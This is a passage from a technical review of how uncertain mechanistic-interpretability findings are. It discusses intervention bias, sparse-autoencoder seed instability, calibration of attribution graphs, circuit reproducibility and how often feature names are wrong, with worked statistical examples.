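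Comparing two models at the same layer can also mislead, if that layer falls at different stages of their computation. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes such a case from a research programme on refusal and moral judgement. The programme compared how strongly adding or removing harmful content changed a model's tendency to refuse, using an asymmetry score that is positive when adding the content has the larger effect. At layer 16, Llama-3.1-8B scored +0.82 and OLMo-3-7B-Instruct scored −0.20, which made Llama look much easier to push into refusing than out of it. At layer 12, the scores were −0.28 and −0.54. Llama's response was already largely determined by layer 16, so removing the harmful content there came too late.

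The strength of an intervention creates a different bias. Erramilli (2026), in *Mechanistic Tomography*, treats interventions as measurements of an unknown set of effects. If researchers change the activations by $\varepsilon$ times a fixed vector $v$ and divide the response by $\varepsilon$, the result differs from the local linear effect by at most

$$\frac{L}{2}\,\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}\|v\|^2+\frac{\tau}{\varepsilon}+\nu$$

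where $L$ limits how sharply the response curves, $\tau$ is error that does not cancel between the normal and changed runs, and $\nu$ is the remaining sampling error. A large intervention therefore increases the error from curvature, while a very small one magnifies any error already present in the response.

In an invented example, reducing a feature's activation by $s$ times its normal value lowers the logit by $0.3s+0.1s^2$. Removing the feature ($s = 1$) lowers the logit by 0.4. Setting it to negative five times its normal activation ($s = 6$), as Ameisen and colleagues did with "say _A", lowers the logit by 5.4. Dividing 5.4 by six gives 0.9, more than twice the effect of removing the feature.

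Ameisen and colleagues suspect they need such large factors because their interventions capture only part of each mechanism. Even if they are right, the exaggerated effect does not estimate what the feature contributes at its normal strength.

Large interventions can also have effects unrelated, or nearly so, to the chosen direction. In an experiment that Reblitz-Richardson revisits, steering Llama-3.1-8B along a "harmfulness" direction reversed 23% of its replies between compliance and refusal. A follow-up compared that direction with 20 random ones at matched strengths. This time the harmfulness direction reversed no replies, while the 95th percentile of the reversal rate for random directions was 61% at one strength and 83% at twice that strength. The random directions had pushed the model towards indecision, where many replies flipped. Without this comparison, the 23% would have looked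 like evidence for a mechanism.

### Features that switch on or off

The edges of an attribution graph describe the features that were active before the intervention, but an intervention can switch features on or off. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) measured how often this happens and how much it matters.

Li used pairs of SAEs on the residual stream at adjacent layers of small Pythia language models. Most were TopK SAEs, which keep only the $k$ features with the highest scores (16 of 32,768 in the main pair). An ordinary graph predicts how an intervention changes these scores but keeps the original 16 features. Li's margin graph applies the predicted changes to all the scores and then selects the top 16 again.

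Across five public pairs, removing one feature changed which features were active in the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. When this happened, the features that switched on or off accounted for most of the total squared change in activations. The median relative error of the predicted change was 0.739 for the ordinary graph and 0.121 for the margin graph. Predicting no change would give an error of 1.

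The error depended heavily on the type of dictionary and the size of the intervention. In a pair of ReLU SAEs, where activations rise smoothly from zero, the ordinary graph's error was only 0.075. When Li reduced a feature in the main TopK pair by 10% instead of removing it, the error was 0.017. The JumpReLU features of a CLT also jump when they cross a threshold, so they could have the same problem. Li's measurements do not show how severe it would be.

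A better prediction of the features did not give a better prediction of the output. Li tested this with sentences where a verb has to agree with its subject, using the change in the logit difference between the right and wrong verb forms. For each intervention, Li inserted the predicted feature activations into the model, kept the reconstruction error from before the intervention, and compared the result with the intervention's actual effect. These are the average errors over 4,893 interventions with a non-negligible effect:

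| Feature activations inserted at the next layer | Mean error (logits) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary graph's prediction | 0.146 |
| Ordinary graph's prediction plus random extra features | 0.185 |
| No change | 0.237 |
| Exact activations after the intervention | 0.269 |
| Margin graph's prediction | 0.285 |

The ordinary graph was 38% better than predicting no change. Surprisingly, even the exact feature activations were worse than predicting no change.

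The reconstruction error $e$ also changes during an intervention. When one feature replaces another near the cutoff, the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ jumps, although the activation $x$ may barely move. The error jumps the other way and cancels the excess change. Li's test kept $e$ constant, so the excess remained and altered the output. The ordinary graph did not have this problem because it never switched features on or off.

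A local replacement model also holds the reconstruction error constant, so Li's result is a reason to treat that assumption as a source of uncertainty. The size of the problem may differ, though, because a CLT approximates only the MLP outputs and leaves the rest of the residual stream intact, whereas Li's SAEs reconstruct the whole stream. The output test also covered only one pair of SAEs and one grammatical task in a 70-million-parameter model.

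The same problem affects longer paths. Li used the ordinary graph to predict the effect of an intervention two layers later, passing the change through the features in between, and the relative error was 0.884. Carrying the change through both layers in the residual stream, without converting it to features halfway, reduced the error to 0.053. The intermediate features make the path readable, but here converting the change to features lost most of the information needed to predict the effect.

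### Controls with known answers

If an intervention fails to confirm a graph, the graph may be wrong, or the experiment may be unable to detect the effect. A positive control, which applies the same procedure where researchers already know an effect exists, helps distinguish these cases.

Reblitz-Richardson's programme tested whether certain directions in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct lay within a set of directions related to morality. At the token where the model decides whether to refuse, the positive controls, which were known moral directions, scored only 0.40 to 0.47, below the 95th percentile for random directions (0.557). The test could not detect moral directions at that token, so a low score there was not evidence that a direction was unrelated to morality.

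In another case, the contributions from attention heads, MLPs and the embedding added up to 3.05 times the actual activation along a "refusal" direction. The calculation had omitted a normalisation step that OLMo applies after each attention and MLP block. Including that step brought the ratio to 0.9999. The original check missed the error because it rejected only sums below 90% of the actual value.

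An outcome near its limit can also hide an effect. In GPT-OSS-20B, inserting reasoning that favoured a harmful request reversed none of seven refusals, which made the refusals look irreversible. In a test of increasingly strong arguments, the strongest reversed six of ten refusals. Similarly, when a model is almost certain of "DAG", the token's probability may hardly move even when its logit falls substantially.

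Reblitz-Richardson describes six failures, all from one research programme and each shown on only one or two of its four models. None concerns an attribution graph. The note includes only failures that someone caught, so it cannot be used to estimate how common such failures are, but it is useful as a list of things to check.

A good way to check the code for attribution graphs is to test the direct edges that constrained patching is guaranteed to confirm. Li ran a similar check by inserting the exact feature activations and the updated reconstruction error, which reproduced the intervention's effect almost perfectly. Random features changed by the same amount can serve as negative controls.

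A model whose mechanism is known in advance provides a stronger positive control. Erramilli used Tracr, a tool that compiles simple programs into transformers, to build models that detect an "A" followed by a "B". A linear prediction from the separate variables for the two letters explained about half of the detector's variance. When the product of the variables was added, the prediction explained all of it. A researcher without access to the program might have attributed the unexplained half to noise.

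### Calibrating the predictions

If a graph's predictions are wrong in a consistent way, researchers can use measured effects to correct them. Erramilli tried this in a small transformer trained on artificial sequences. Gradients predicted the effects of changing combinations of 32 internal locations, but the predictions were too big for large changes. On combinations held out for testing, the predictions explained 82% of the variance in the measured effects. Multiplying every prediction by a single fitted constant raised this to 96%, and eight measurements were enough to fit a constant that reached about 95%.

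One constant is not always enough. Erramilli also studied GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Alice gave a book to". Removing three attention heads that promote "Bob" lowered the logit lead of "Bob" over "Alice" by 0.46, and removing eight backup heads lowered it by 0.35. Adding these effects predicts a drop of 0.81 when both groups are removed. The measured drop was 1.87, because the backup heads matter more once the main ones are gone.

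On held-out combinations of heads, a model that added the effects of three groups explained 75% of the variance. Allowing the effect of the main heads to depend on a third group, which works against them, raised this to 89%. A common multiplier cannot represent this dependence. For refusals in Qwen-2.5-7B, however, a calibrated additive model explained 98% of the variance, and including interactions did not detectably reduce the average error. Researchers therefore need to test whether a simple correction is adequate for the behaviour they are studying.

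None of these experiments used an attribution graph, but the same approach would work for one:

1. Define the intervention completely, including its strength, its layer range, the outcome and whether attention stays fixed.
2. Choose prompts and features without looking at the measured effects. Include features with small predicted effects, and set some prompts aside.
3. For each intervention, calculate the predicted effect $p_i$ in the local replacement model and measure the effect $m_i$ in the original model, keeping the signs and using the same unit.
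4. Fit a line to the results, and check it on the prompts set aside:

$$m_i = \alpha + \beta p_i + \eta_i$$

If the predictions were perfect, $\alpha$ and every remainder $\eta_i$ would be 0, and $\beta$ would be 1. A $\beta$ of 0.6 means that the predicted effects need to shrink by 40%. Following the GUM, researchers should correct this bias and include the remaining scatter in the error budget.

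If $s$ is the standard deviation of the remainders, $n$ the number of independent interventions and $\bar p$ the average prediction, the corrected prediction for a new intervention is $\alpha+\beta p$, with the standard uncertainty

$$u = s\,\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{n}+\frac{(p-\bar p)^2}{\sum_i(p_i-\bar p)^2}}$$

The 1 represents the scatter of individual effects, and the other terms represent uncertainty about the line. As an invented example, suppose 40 interventions give $\alpha = 0.1$, $\beta = 0.6$ and $s = 0.3$, and their predictions have a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.8. If the graph predicts a drop of 2.0 in the "DAG" logit, we expect to measure a drop of 1.3 ± 0.31. For the average effect of many interventions with the same prediction, we leave out the 1 and get 1.3 ± 0.06.

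The formula assumes the scatter is similar for all predictions. Ameisen and colleagues' results suggest it will often grow with the number of layers between the intervention and the outcome, so short and long paths probably need separate calibrations. Several interventions on one prompt are not independent observations. The scatter already includes the effect of reconstruction error on the predictions, so the budget should not count that effect again.

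Statisticians who calibrate computer simulations have a similar idea, which they call model discrepancy. A common form is

$$m(x) = \beta\,p(x) + \delta(x) + \epsilon$$

Here $x$ describes the conditions, $\delta(x)$ is the difference between the simulation and reality that remains even with the best settings, and $\epsilon$ is measurement noise. The local replacement model is the simulation, and the original model is reality. Repeating an intervention on the same prompt gives almost exactly the same result, so $\epsilon$ is close to zero and nearly all the scatter comes from $\delta(x)$. Modelling how $\delta$ varies, for instance with path length or the size of the reconstruction error, could reduce the uncertainty more than fitting a single straight line.

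Measuring the effect of one specific intervention is usually better than predicting it, and can be quicker. On an A100 GPU, Li needed 2.9 milliseconds to compute 48 interventions exactly and 10.3 milliseconds to predict them with the margin graph. Calibration is more useful when a graph implies thousands of effects and researchers can test only a sample.

Even a perfect fit for total effects does not show that the graph has the right path. To test the path, researchers would have to also calibrate the predictions for intermediate features such as "say D_", or hold "say D_" constant while suppressing "Digital".

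## How much does a result change with prompts, settings and training runs?

A calibration on 40 interventions shows how much the results vary between those interventions, but not how much they would change with another dictionary or other analysis settings, because it used the same dictionary and settings throughout.

In metrology, repeatability is how closely results agree when the same people repeat a measurement with the same equipment under the same conditions. Reproducibility is how closely they agree when conditions change, for instance when another laboratory uses another instrument. Recomputing the same graph tests only repeatability, while comparing results across prompts, settings and dictionaries tests reproducibility.

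### Separating the sources of variance

Suppose researchers want to know how far the "DAG" logit drops on average when they suppress the "Digital" features. The answer depends on which features the dictionary has for "Digital". They therefore train $m$ dictionaries that differ only in their random seed, and test each on its own random sample of $n$ prompts. This is a nested design, because each prompt belongs to only one dictionary. The drop on prompt $p$ with dictionary $d$ is

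$$y_{dp} = \mu + b_d + \varepsilon_{dp}$$

where $\mu$ is the average over all such dictionaries and prompts, $b_d$ is the deviation of one dictionary, with variance $\sigma_D^2$, and $\varepsilon_{dp}$ is the deviation of one prompt, with variance $\sigma_P^2$. If all the deviations are independent, the variance of the overall mean is

$$u^2(\bar y) = \frac{\sigma_D^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_P^2}{mn}$$

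More prompts per dictionary reduce only the second term. With invented standard deviations of 0.4 between dictionaries and 1.0 between prompts, we get:

| Dictionaries | Prompts per dictionary | Standard uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 25 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 2,500 | 0.20 |

Someone with one dictionary and 100 prompts would calculate $1.0/\sqrt{100} = 0.1$ from the scatter and have no way of noticing the rest.

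Suppose four dictionaries with 25 prompts each give average drops of 1.6, 2.5, 2.1 and 1.8. The variance of these averages is 0.153, of which prompt sampling contributes $1.0^2/25 = 0.04$. That leaves 0.113 for the dictionaries, a standard deviation of about 0.34. Calculating the uncertainty of the overall mean doesn't require separating the two variances. It is the standard deviation of the four averages divided by $\sqrt{4}$, or 0.20. With only four values, a 95% range needs a coverage factor of 3.2 instead of 2, which gives 2.0 ± 0.6.

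Researchers can treat settings as a level between dictionaries and prompts. If they test each dictionary with $k$ settings drawn from a list, and each setting on $n$ new prompts, the formula gains the term $\sigma_S^2/(mk)$ and the last term becomes $\sigma_P^2/(mkn)$. The list should include only equally defensible ways to measure the same thing. It should exclude intervention strength, because changing the strength changes the quantity being measured.

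Reusing the same prompts for every dictionary takes less work, but an unusual prompt shifts all the dictionaries' averages in the same direction. Using more prompts reduces this shared part of the prompt variance, but using more dictionaries does not.

### Repeatable scores that depend on the training run

Chanin (2026, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*) measured both kinds of agreement for SAEBench, a widely used set of tests for sparse autoencoder (SAE) quality. To measure repeatability, Chanin ran each test five times on the same SAE, which had about 65,000 features, and changed only the seed for the test's own random steps, such as choosing which features to sample. The coefficient of variation (CV) is the standard deviation divided by the mean.

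| Test | Mean score | CV | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 5 features | 0.800 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.839 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 feature | 0.722 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 features | 0.174 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 features | 0.094 | 23% | 0.083 |

Sparse probing measures how well a few features can classify texts, for instance by language, and sae-probes does the same with many more datasets. In automated interpretation, one language model describes features and another uses the descriptions to predict when they activate. The last two tests remove selected features and measure the effect on a classifier. These two tests have high CVs partly because their average scores are low.

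The last column shows how far apart two SAEs must score, with one run each, before the difference is significant at the 95% level. If $s$ is the standard deviation over the five runs, this threshold is

$$2.78 \times \sqrt{2}\; s \approx 3.93\,s$$

The $\sqrt{2}$ is there because both scores are noisy. The 2.78 replaces the usual 1.96 because five runs give only a rough estimate of $s$.

These thresholds cover noise in the test, but not differences between training runs. Chanin trained four variants of an SAE with three seeds each, scored them at several points in training, and used a nested analysis to split the variance of each score. For sparse probing with one feature, the variant accounted for 5% of the variance, the training seed for 71%, and the point in training for 24%. The same test had a CV of only 1.2% on a fixed SAE, so the test is fairly repeatable, but its scores mostly reflect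 differences between seeds. Differences between variants were clearly larger than chance on only seven of the 34 scores. The variance shares are imprecise because each variant had only three seeds.

A repeatable test can still be invalid. When Chanin shuffled an SAE's decoder vectors, so that features were no longer paired with the vectors they had learned, the sparse probing score only fell from 0.858 to 0.857. Sparse probing uses only the features' activations, so it can't detect damage to the decoder.

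### Training the dictionary again

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations, varying only the initial weights. They counted a feature as reappearing in another run if that run's SAE had a decoder vector with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the feature's own. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About half (52%) reappeared in at least 95% of them, and 10% in at most 5%. All the runs drew their training data in the same order, so changing the data as well might lower the agreement.

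The unstable features were less important individually. They were active less frequently, often responded to surface details such as word fragments, and had little effect on reconstruction or predictions when removed. As a group, they spanned much the same subspace in every run. The SAEs seem to divide a shared region of the activation space differently, so a claim about a supernode may hold across seeds more reliably than a claim about a single feature.

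The share of unstable features also depends on the type of SAE. It was below 1% for ReLU SAEs and 10% for the main TopK SAEs, but the ReLU SAEs explained less of the variance (83–86%, compared with 89%). Choosing a dictionary that reduces the uncertainty from seeds can therefore increase the uncertainty from reconstruction error.

Attribution graphs are usually built with transcoders, where agreement may be lower. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, two TopK transcoders with about 32,000 features each shared only 9,800 of them, and two with a million features each shared 22,000. This comparison used a stricter criterion, which required both the encoder and the decoder to match. Most of the shared features corresponded to single neurons.

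None of these percentages can go directly into an uncertainty budget, because a claim may survive changes in many features or fail because of a change in one. The budget line for seeds should be the $\sigma_D$ of the claim itself. To estimate it, researchers need several dictionaries and must decide in advance how to find the "Digital" features in each. If only one dictionary is available, they can use a Type B evaluation, taking $\sigma_D$ from experiments with similar dictionaries.

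### Pruning the same graph in different ways

Pruning thresholds affect which path an analyst sees, as well as how complete the graph is. Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, prunes one attribution graph under $B$ configurations, each with its own thresholds for nodes and edges, and calculates how often each edge survives:

$$s(e) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\mathbf{1}\big[e\in E^{(b)}\big]$$

Here $E^{(b)}$ is the set of edges that configuration $b$ keeps. Edges with an inclusion frequency $s(e)$ of 1 form the consensus circuit. Parekh calls an edge "contingent" if at least half of the configurations, but not all, keep it, and "noise" if fewer than half do.

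If every stricter configuration keeps a subset of what the looser ones keep, the consensus is the strictest graph. Parekh avoids this by pairing strict node thresholds with loose edge thresholds, and loose node thresholds with strict edge thresholds. Across nine such configurations, the average Jaccard index between two pruned graphs was 0.33 for Gemma 2 2B and 0.35 for Llama 3.2 1B. The Jaccard index is the number of edges in both graphs divided by the number in either, so at these values two graphs of equal size would share about half their edges.

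The consensus circuits had about one-fortieth as many edges as all the pruned graphs combined, but still carried 81% of the full graph's absolute edge weight in Gemma and 89% in Llama. Parekh also tested them on 20 prompts by copying the consensus nodes' activations from one prompt into another with a different answer. This moved the logits towards the first prompt's answer by 19.4 on average. Copying the same number of random nodes moved them by 6.8, and copying every node that survived any configuration moved them by 34.2. Strangely, copying nodes chosen to match the consensus nodes in influence moved them by only 1.6, less than copying random nodes did.

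So the consensus nodes do matter to the output. But an edge's inclusion frequency is not the probability that the edge exists in the original model. All the pruned graphs come from the same graph, with one prompt, one dictionary and frozen attention, so a spurious edge introduced by the dictionary can appear in all of them. The frequency also depends on the choice of configurations. An edge kept by six out of nine has a frequency of 0.67. Adding three looser configurations that all keep it raises this to 0.75 without adding any evidence about the model.

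Parekh states that the frequencies depend on the chosen configurations and don't guarantee any error rate. In an analysis with three configurations, the rank correlation between an edge's frequency and the effect of removing it was only 0.29. The frequencies are useful for finding edges that an analyst would lose with slightly different thresholds.

### Sampling other prompts

More evidence about prompts comes from circuit discovery, which looks for important connections between whole components, such as attention heads, over a dataset. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) scored each connection by how much the output changes when that connection carries the signal from an altered prompt. In GPT-2 small, the exact scores had a coefficient of variation (CV) of about 0.5 across prompts. Scores from edge attribution patching (EAP), a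 faster method that estimates them from gradients, often had a CV above 1.

If a connection's score has a coefficient of variation (CV) of 0.5 across prompts, its average over 100 independent prompts has a relative standard uncertainty of only 5%. However, circuit discovery then keeps only the highest-scoring connections, so a small change in a score near the cutoff can add or remove a connection.

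Méloux and colleagues measured how much circuits found with EAP-IG, which averages gradients over several steps between the original and the altered prompt, vary with the dataset. They bootstrapped the original dataset, drawing 100 new datasets from it with replacement, and found a circuit for each. The average Jaccard index between circuits was 0.56 over three models and three tasks. With newly generated datasets it was 0.79. New samples of the same size should vary about as much as bootstrap samples, so the gap is surprising and the two figures may not be directly comparable. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest 0.8 under bootstrapping as the minimum for calling a circuit stable, well above their own average.

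Settings had an even larger effect in some cases. One comparison covered seven combinations of settings for a task in which Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct has to name a later year. In six of them, the circuit's prediction differed from the full model's on 19–20% of inputs. But one of these six circuits, with ten connections, shared only three with the most typical circuit, which had 28 (a Jaccard index of 0.086). Their error rates were almost equal, so they can't be used to choose between the two circuits.

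Some settings change what is being measured (the measurand). *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) gives the example of sentences such as one in which Alice gives Bob a book. Setting the components outside a circuit to zero tests whether the circuit includes the mechanism for deciding that a name comes next, whereas setting them to their average values assumes that decision has already been made.

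### When prompts use different mechanisms

The nested formula treats prompts as random deviations around one average, which is misleading if the model handles them differently. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) combined addition problems with questions about which object is in which box, and looked for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The faithfulness scores below measure roughly what share of the full model's preference for the right answer a circuit preserves.

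| Dataset used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit scores at least as well as the separate ones on both tasks, but it mostly combines them. Of its connections, 15% appear only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the box circuit and 28% in both. A high faithfulness score therefore does not show that there is one mechanism.

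A circuit found on one version of a task may not work on another. Rai and colleagues compared circuits for pairs of task versions, such as active and passive sentences. In 43 of 136 pairs, each circuit also worked on the other version. In 86 pairs only one did, and in 7 pairs neither did. The one-way cases are ambiguous because one circuit may contain the other. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a circuit for questions about the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions, but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

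Suppose suppressing "Digital" lowers the logit by 3.0 on half of the prompts and by 1.0 on the other half. With enough prompts, researchers could report an average drop of 2.0 with a tiny standard uncertainty, although no single prompt shows a drop of 2.0. They would do better to group the prompts first and report an average for each group. Rai and colleagues do this by clustering prompts with similar connection scores, and treat the clusters as hypotheses. Testing the groups on new prompts would guard against clusters that only reflect noise.

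### A single consistency score

All these checks require many runs. Krasnovsky (2025), in *Measuring Uncertainty in Transformer Circuits with Effective Information Consistency*, proposes a score that needs only one run of the model and its derivatives. It is meant to measure how coherently a given circuit works on one input:

$$\mathrm{EICS} = \frac{\widetilde{\Delta\mathrm{EI}}}{1+C}, \qquad C = \frac{\sqrt{\sum_{u\to v}\|J_{u\to v}a_u-a_v\|^2}}{\sqrt{\sum_{u\to v}\big(\|a_u\|^2+\|a_v\|^2\big)}}$$

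The numerator of EICS estimates how much more information about small input changes passes through the whole circuit than through its parts, as a fraction of the total. $C$ measures disagreement along the edges by comparing each target's activation $a_v$ with a linear prediction from the source's activation $a_u$, using the matrix of derivatives $J_{u\to v}$. The original adds a small constant to the denominator of $C$ to avoid division by zero.

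This definition of disagreement has a problem when a node has several inputs. If a node's activation of 5 is the sum of 3 from one source and 2 from another, the two edges have errors of 2 and 3, even though together they explain the activation exactly. Nodes in attribution graphs usually have many inputs, so $C$ would be above zero even for a perfect graph.

Krasnovsky validates the score only on a simulated circuit with six nodes and random weights, where the score falls as noise increases. The simulation also makes the circuit's two branches less alike as noise increases, so part of the fall comes from the simulation's design. Krasnovsky leaves tests on language models for later and suggests comparing questions with verifiable answers to prompts that tend to make models hallucinate.

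Even if the score passed that test, it would indicate when a model's answer is likely to be wrong, not how uncertain a mechanistic claim is. The score uses a fixed circuit and doesn't vary the prompts, settings or dictionary, so it cannot replace any of the variance terms above.

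## How often are the names given to features wrong?

Renaming a feature changes the explanation but none of the effects, so researchers can use interventions to confirm every effect along a path even if the names on it are wrong. The published tests can't be combined into a single error rate for names because they cover different kinds of units and measure different things. But when researchers could check names against known answers, they found many mistakes.

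The name "Digital" is too broad for a feature that is active on the word only in company names, and too narrow for one that is also active on "electronic". It names the wrong concept if the feature actually responds to adjectives in the middle of a title. When analysts combine features into supernodes, one may put "Digital" and "Analytics" together as technology words while another keeps them apart. The choice of grouping changes the explanation, but a different grouping isn't necessarily a mistake, since there may be no single correct one.

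### Names from examples

To name a feature, analysts usually start with its top-activating examples, the texts in a large collection on which it is most active. They may also look at the tokens it promotes and its neighbours in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes began with labels from an automated pipeline, but generally found human labels more reliable.

The researchers could check their feature names completely for addition, because there are only 10,000 ways to add two numbers from 0 to 99. They plotted exactly when each feature was active and found that they had made "numerous mistakes" when naming features from examples alone. One feature was for adding a number that ends in 6 to a number that ends in 9, but they had thought it was for sums that end in 5 because of what came next in the examples.

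Of the two fractions that show how well a name fits, precision is low if the name is too broad, and recall is low if it is too narrow:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{inputs that fit the name and activate the feature}}{\text{inputs that fit the name}}$$

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{inputs that fit the name and activate the feature}}{\text{inputs that activate the feature}}$$

Of the 10,000 sums, 1,000 end in 5. If the feature is active exactly when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, it is active on 200 of them. The name "sum ends in 5" then has a recall of 100% but a precision of only 20%. Top-activating examples cannot reveal the low precision, because they never include the other 800 sums that end in 5, such as 31+44.

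The name also puts the feature at the wrong step of the calculation. A feature for the sum would mean the model had already found the last digit, but this feature helps to find it.

Ameisen and colleagues think their names for features are typically much too coarse to explain exactly when the features are active in ordinary text. They wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all twelve, but found none. "Say 'during'" would therefore be too broad a name for any of the features they found. Features also seemed to become less general as the dictionary grew.

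The name given to a neuron can also depend on which texts researchers examine. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked for patterns in the ten sentences that most activated various neurons in BERT, an early language model. One neuron seemed to stand for the meaning of songs when they used questions from Quora, but for dated historical events when they used Wikipedia. Across four text collections, they found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron.

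They also tried random directions in the activation space and sentences picked at random, with two annotators for each set of sentences:

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Random directions | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The annotators found patterns for random directions as often as for neurons, so a clear pattern does not show that the model uses the direction for that concept. This illusion may be less common with sparse features than with BERT's neurons. Still, checking a feature's name on a second text collection takes little work.

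### What automated scores miss

Most studies score names automatically. In a *simulation* test, a language model reads the name and predicts how active the feature will be on each token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations. In a *detection* test, the language model only has to pick out the texts that activate the feature.

A name can score well on such tests and still fit badly. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 names GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. All had simulation scores of at least 0.8, which put them in roughly the top 0.6%. For each name, a language model listed 20 words or phrases that fit it and put them into sentences. It also labelled whether the name fit other strings known to activate the neuron.

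The names had an average precision of 0.64 and an average recall of 0.50, so about a third of what a typical name covered did not activate the neuron, and the name missed half of what did. A neuron named "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. Among these 300 names, those with higher simulation scores did not fit better (the correlation was −0.1), but the scores covered such a narrow range that this correlation is weak evidence about names in general.

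Huang and colleagues explain how a bad name can get a perfect score in the simulation test, which used five top-activating texts and five random ones. A neuron that is active only on "2000" might be named "2000 or 2001", which has a precision of about 50%. If one text in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random texts contains it is only 0.5%, so the test will almost never expose the mistake.

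Tests with equal numbers of activating and non-activating texts have a similar weakness. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), five medical experts used the names of SAE features to predict whether 30 passages would activate them. Their averaged answers missed three of the 15 activating passages and were right on the other 15, so recall was 80% and precision 100%. The features came from the 60 with the highest interpretability scores, so the error rate for ordinary features is probably higher.

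The perfect precision is also less impressive than it looks. With no false alarms in 15 passages, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 18% (a one-sided 95% limit). Suppose a feature is active on 1% of ordinary passages. Even with a false-alarm rate of 1%, precision on ordinary text would be

$$\frac{0.8\times0.01}{0.8\times0.01+0.01\times0.99}\approx 45\%$$

and with a rate of 18% it would be about 4%. To find out whether a name is too broad, researchers need many texts that fit the name, including near misses, rather than a few random texts.

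An individual feature's score may not be repeatable. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored about 250 SAE features per experiment, then redrew the activating examples from the same collection. For Pythia-160M, the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between features, was 0.18 for detection and about zero for simulation. The ten highest-scoring features in one draw overlapped with the ten highest-scoring in another about as much as chance would predict.

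Yet the average detection score was between 0.66 and 0.69 on all four text collections they tried. Chanin likewise found that average interpretation scores hardly change when the test is repeated on the same SAE. A stable average is useful for comparing dictionaries, but an explanation of "DAG" depends on a few particular features. (The intraclass correlation would also be low if all the features were about equally easy to interpret, so it does not prove that every score is mostly noise.)

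### Testing what a feature does

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons had the effects their names implied, using prompts such as "The year after 2023 is". If a neuron carries the year, replacing its activation with the one from a prompt about another year should change the answer accordingly. They found no evidence of such effects.

Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, use both kinds of evidence. Their method, from November 2025, tests every important feature in a graph on four or five related prompts and names it by fixed rules. On "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", one feature was most active on "is", so it looked like a feature for that word. On the other prompts, it was most active on "is", "the" or "as", but always just before "capital", so the method named it "Say (capital)".

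They then tested the names by swapping entities. To turn a question about Indiana into one about Minnesota, they suppressed the features named after Indiana's city, state or capital and amplified the corresponding ones for Minnesota. A swap succeeded if the answer changed to the new one. The random features in this table match the named ones in number and layer:

| Type of question | Swaps | Success with named features | Success with random features |
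|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a US state | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of a book | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of a company | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a painter | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

The names clearly contain information about what the features do. But the success rates are optimistic, because for each swap Birardi and Paulo kept the best of seven combinations of feature groups and searched for a strength that worked. With all three groups at the default strength, only about 31% of the state swaps succeeded.

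Some failures look like naming errors. Amplifying the "Kansas" features produced "Hutchinson" instead of Topeka, apparently because the features represented Kansas cities in general. Features named after a company seemed to represent its products, and amplifying those for Oculus produced "Rift" instead of the founder's name. But a swap can also fail because the model rarely predicts the new answer in the first place, so the failure rate doesn't measure how often the names are wrong.

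Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, automate both the grouping and the naming. They used individual MLP neurons instead of dictionary features. For each group of neurons, one language model writes two descriptions, one of the prompt tokens that activate the group and one of the output tokens that it promotes. Another model uses the descriptions to predict the actual numbers. On eight supernodes that people had put together for the Dallas question, the average correlations were:

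| Description written by | Input tokens | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Language model | 0.77 | 0.81 |

The language model had an advantage, because the comparison used the best of its 20 attempts at each description, chosen by the same score.

Good scores of this kind do not guarantee that a name predicts the effect of an intervention. Arora and colleagues also studied a prompt that made Llama 3.1 8B Instruct give harmful advice about pills in 28% of its replies. Switching off the group named "pills safety redirect" raised this to 88%, as we would expect from the name. But switching off "medication safety deflection" lowered it to 0%, and switching off "unsafe pill advice framing" raised it to 56%. Both results are the opposite of what the names suggest, and with 50 replies per condition they are unlikely to be due to chance. The descriptions cover effects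 on the next token, so they may be accurate and still mislead about a whole reply.

### Groups that another analyst would not make

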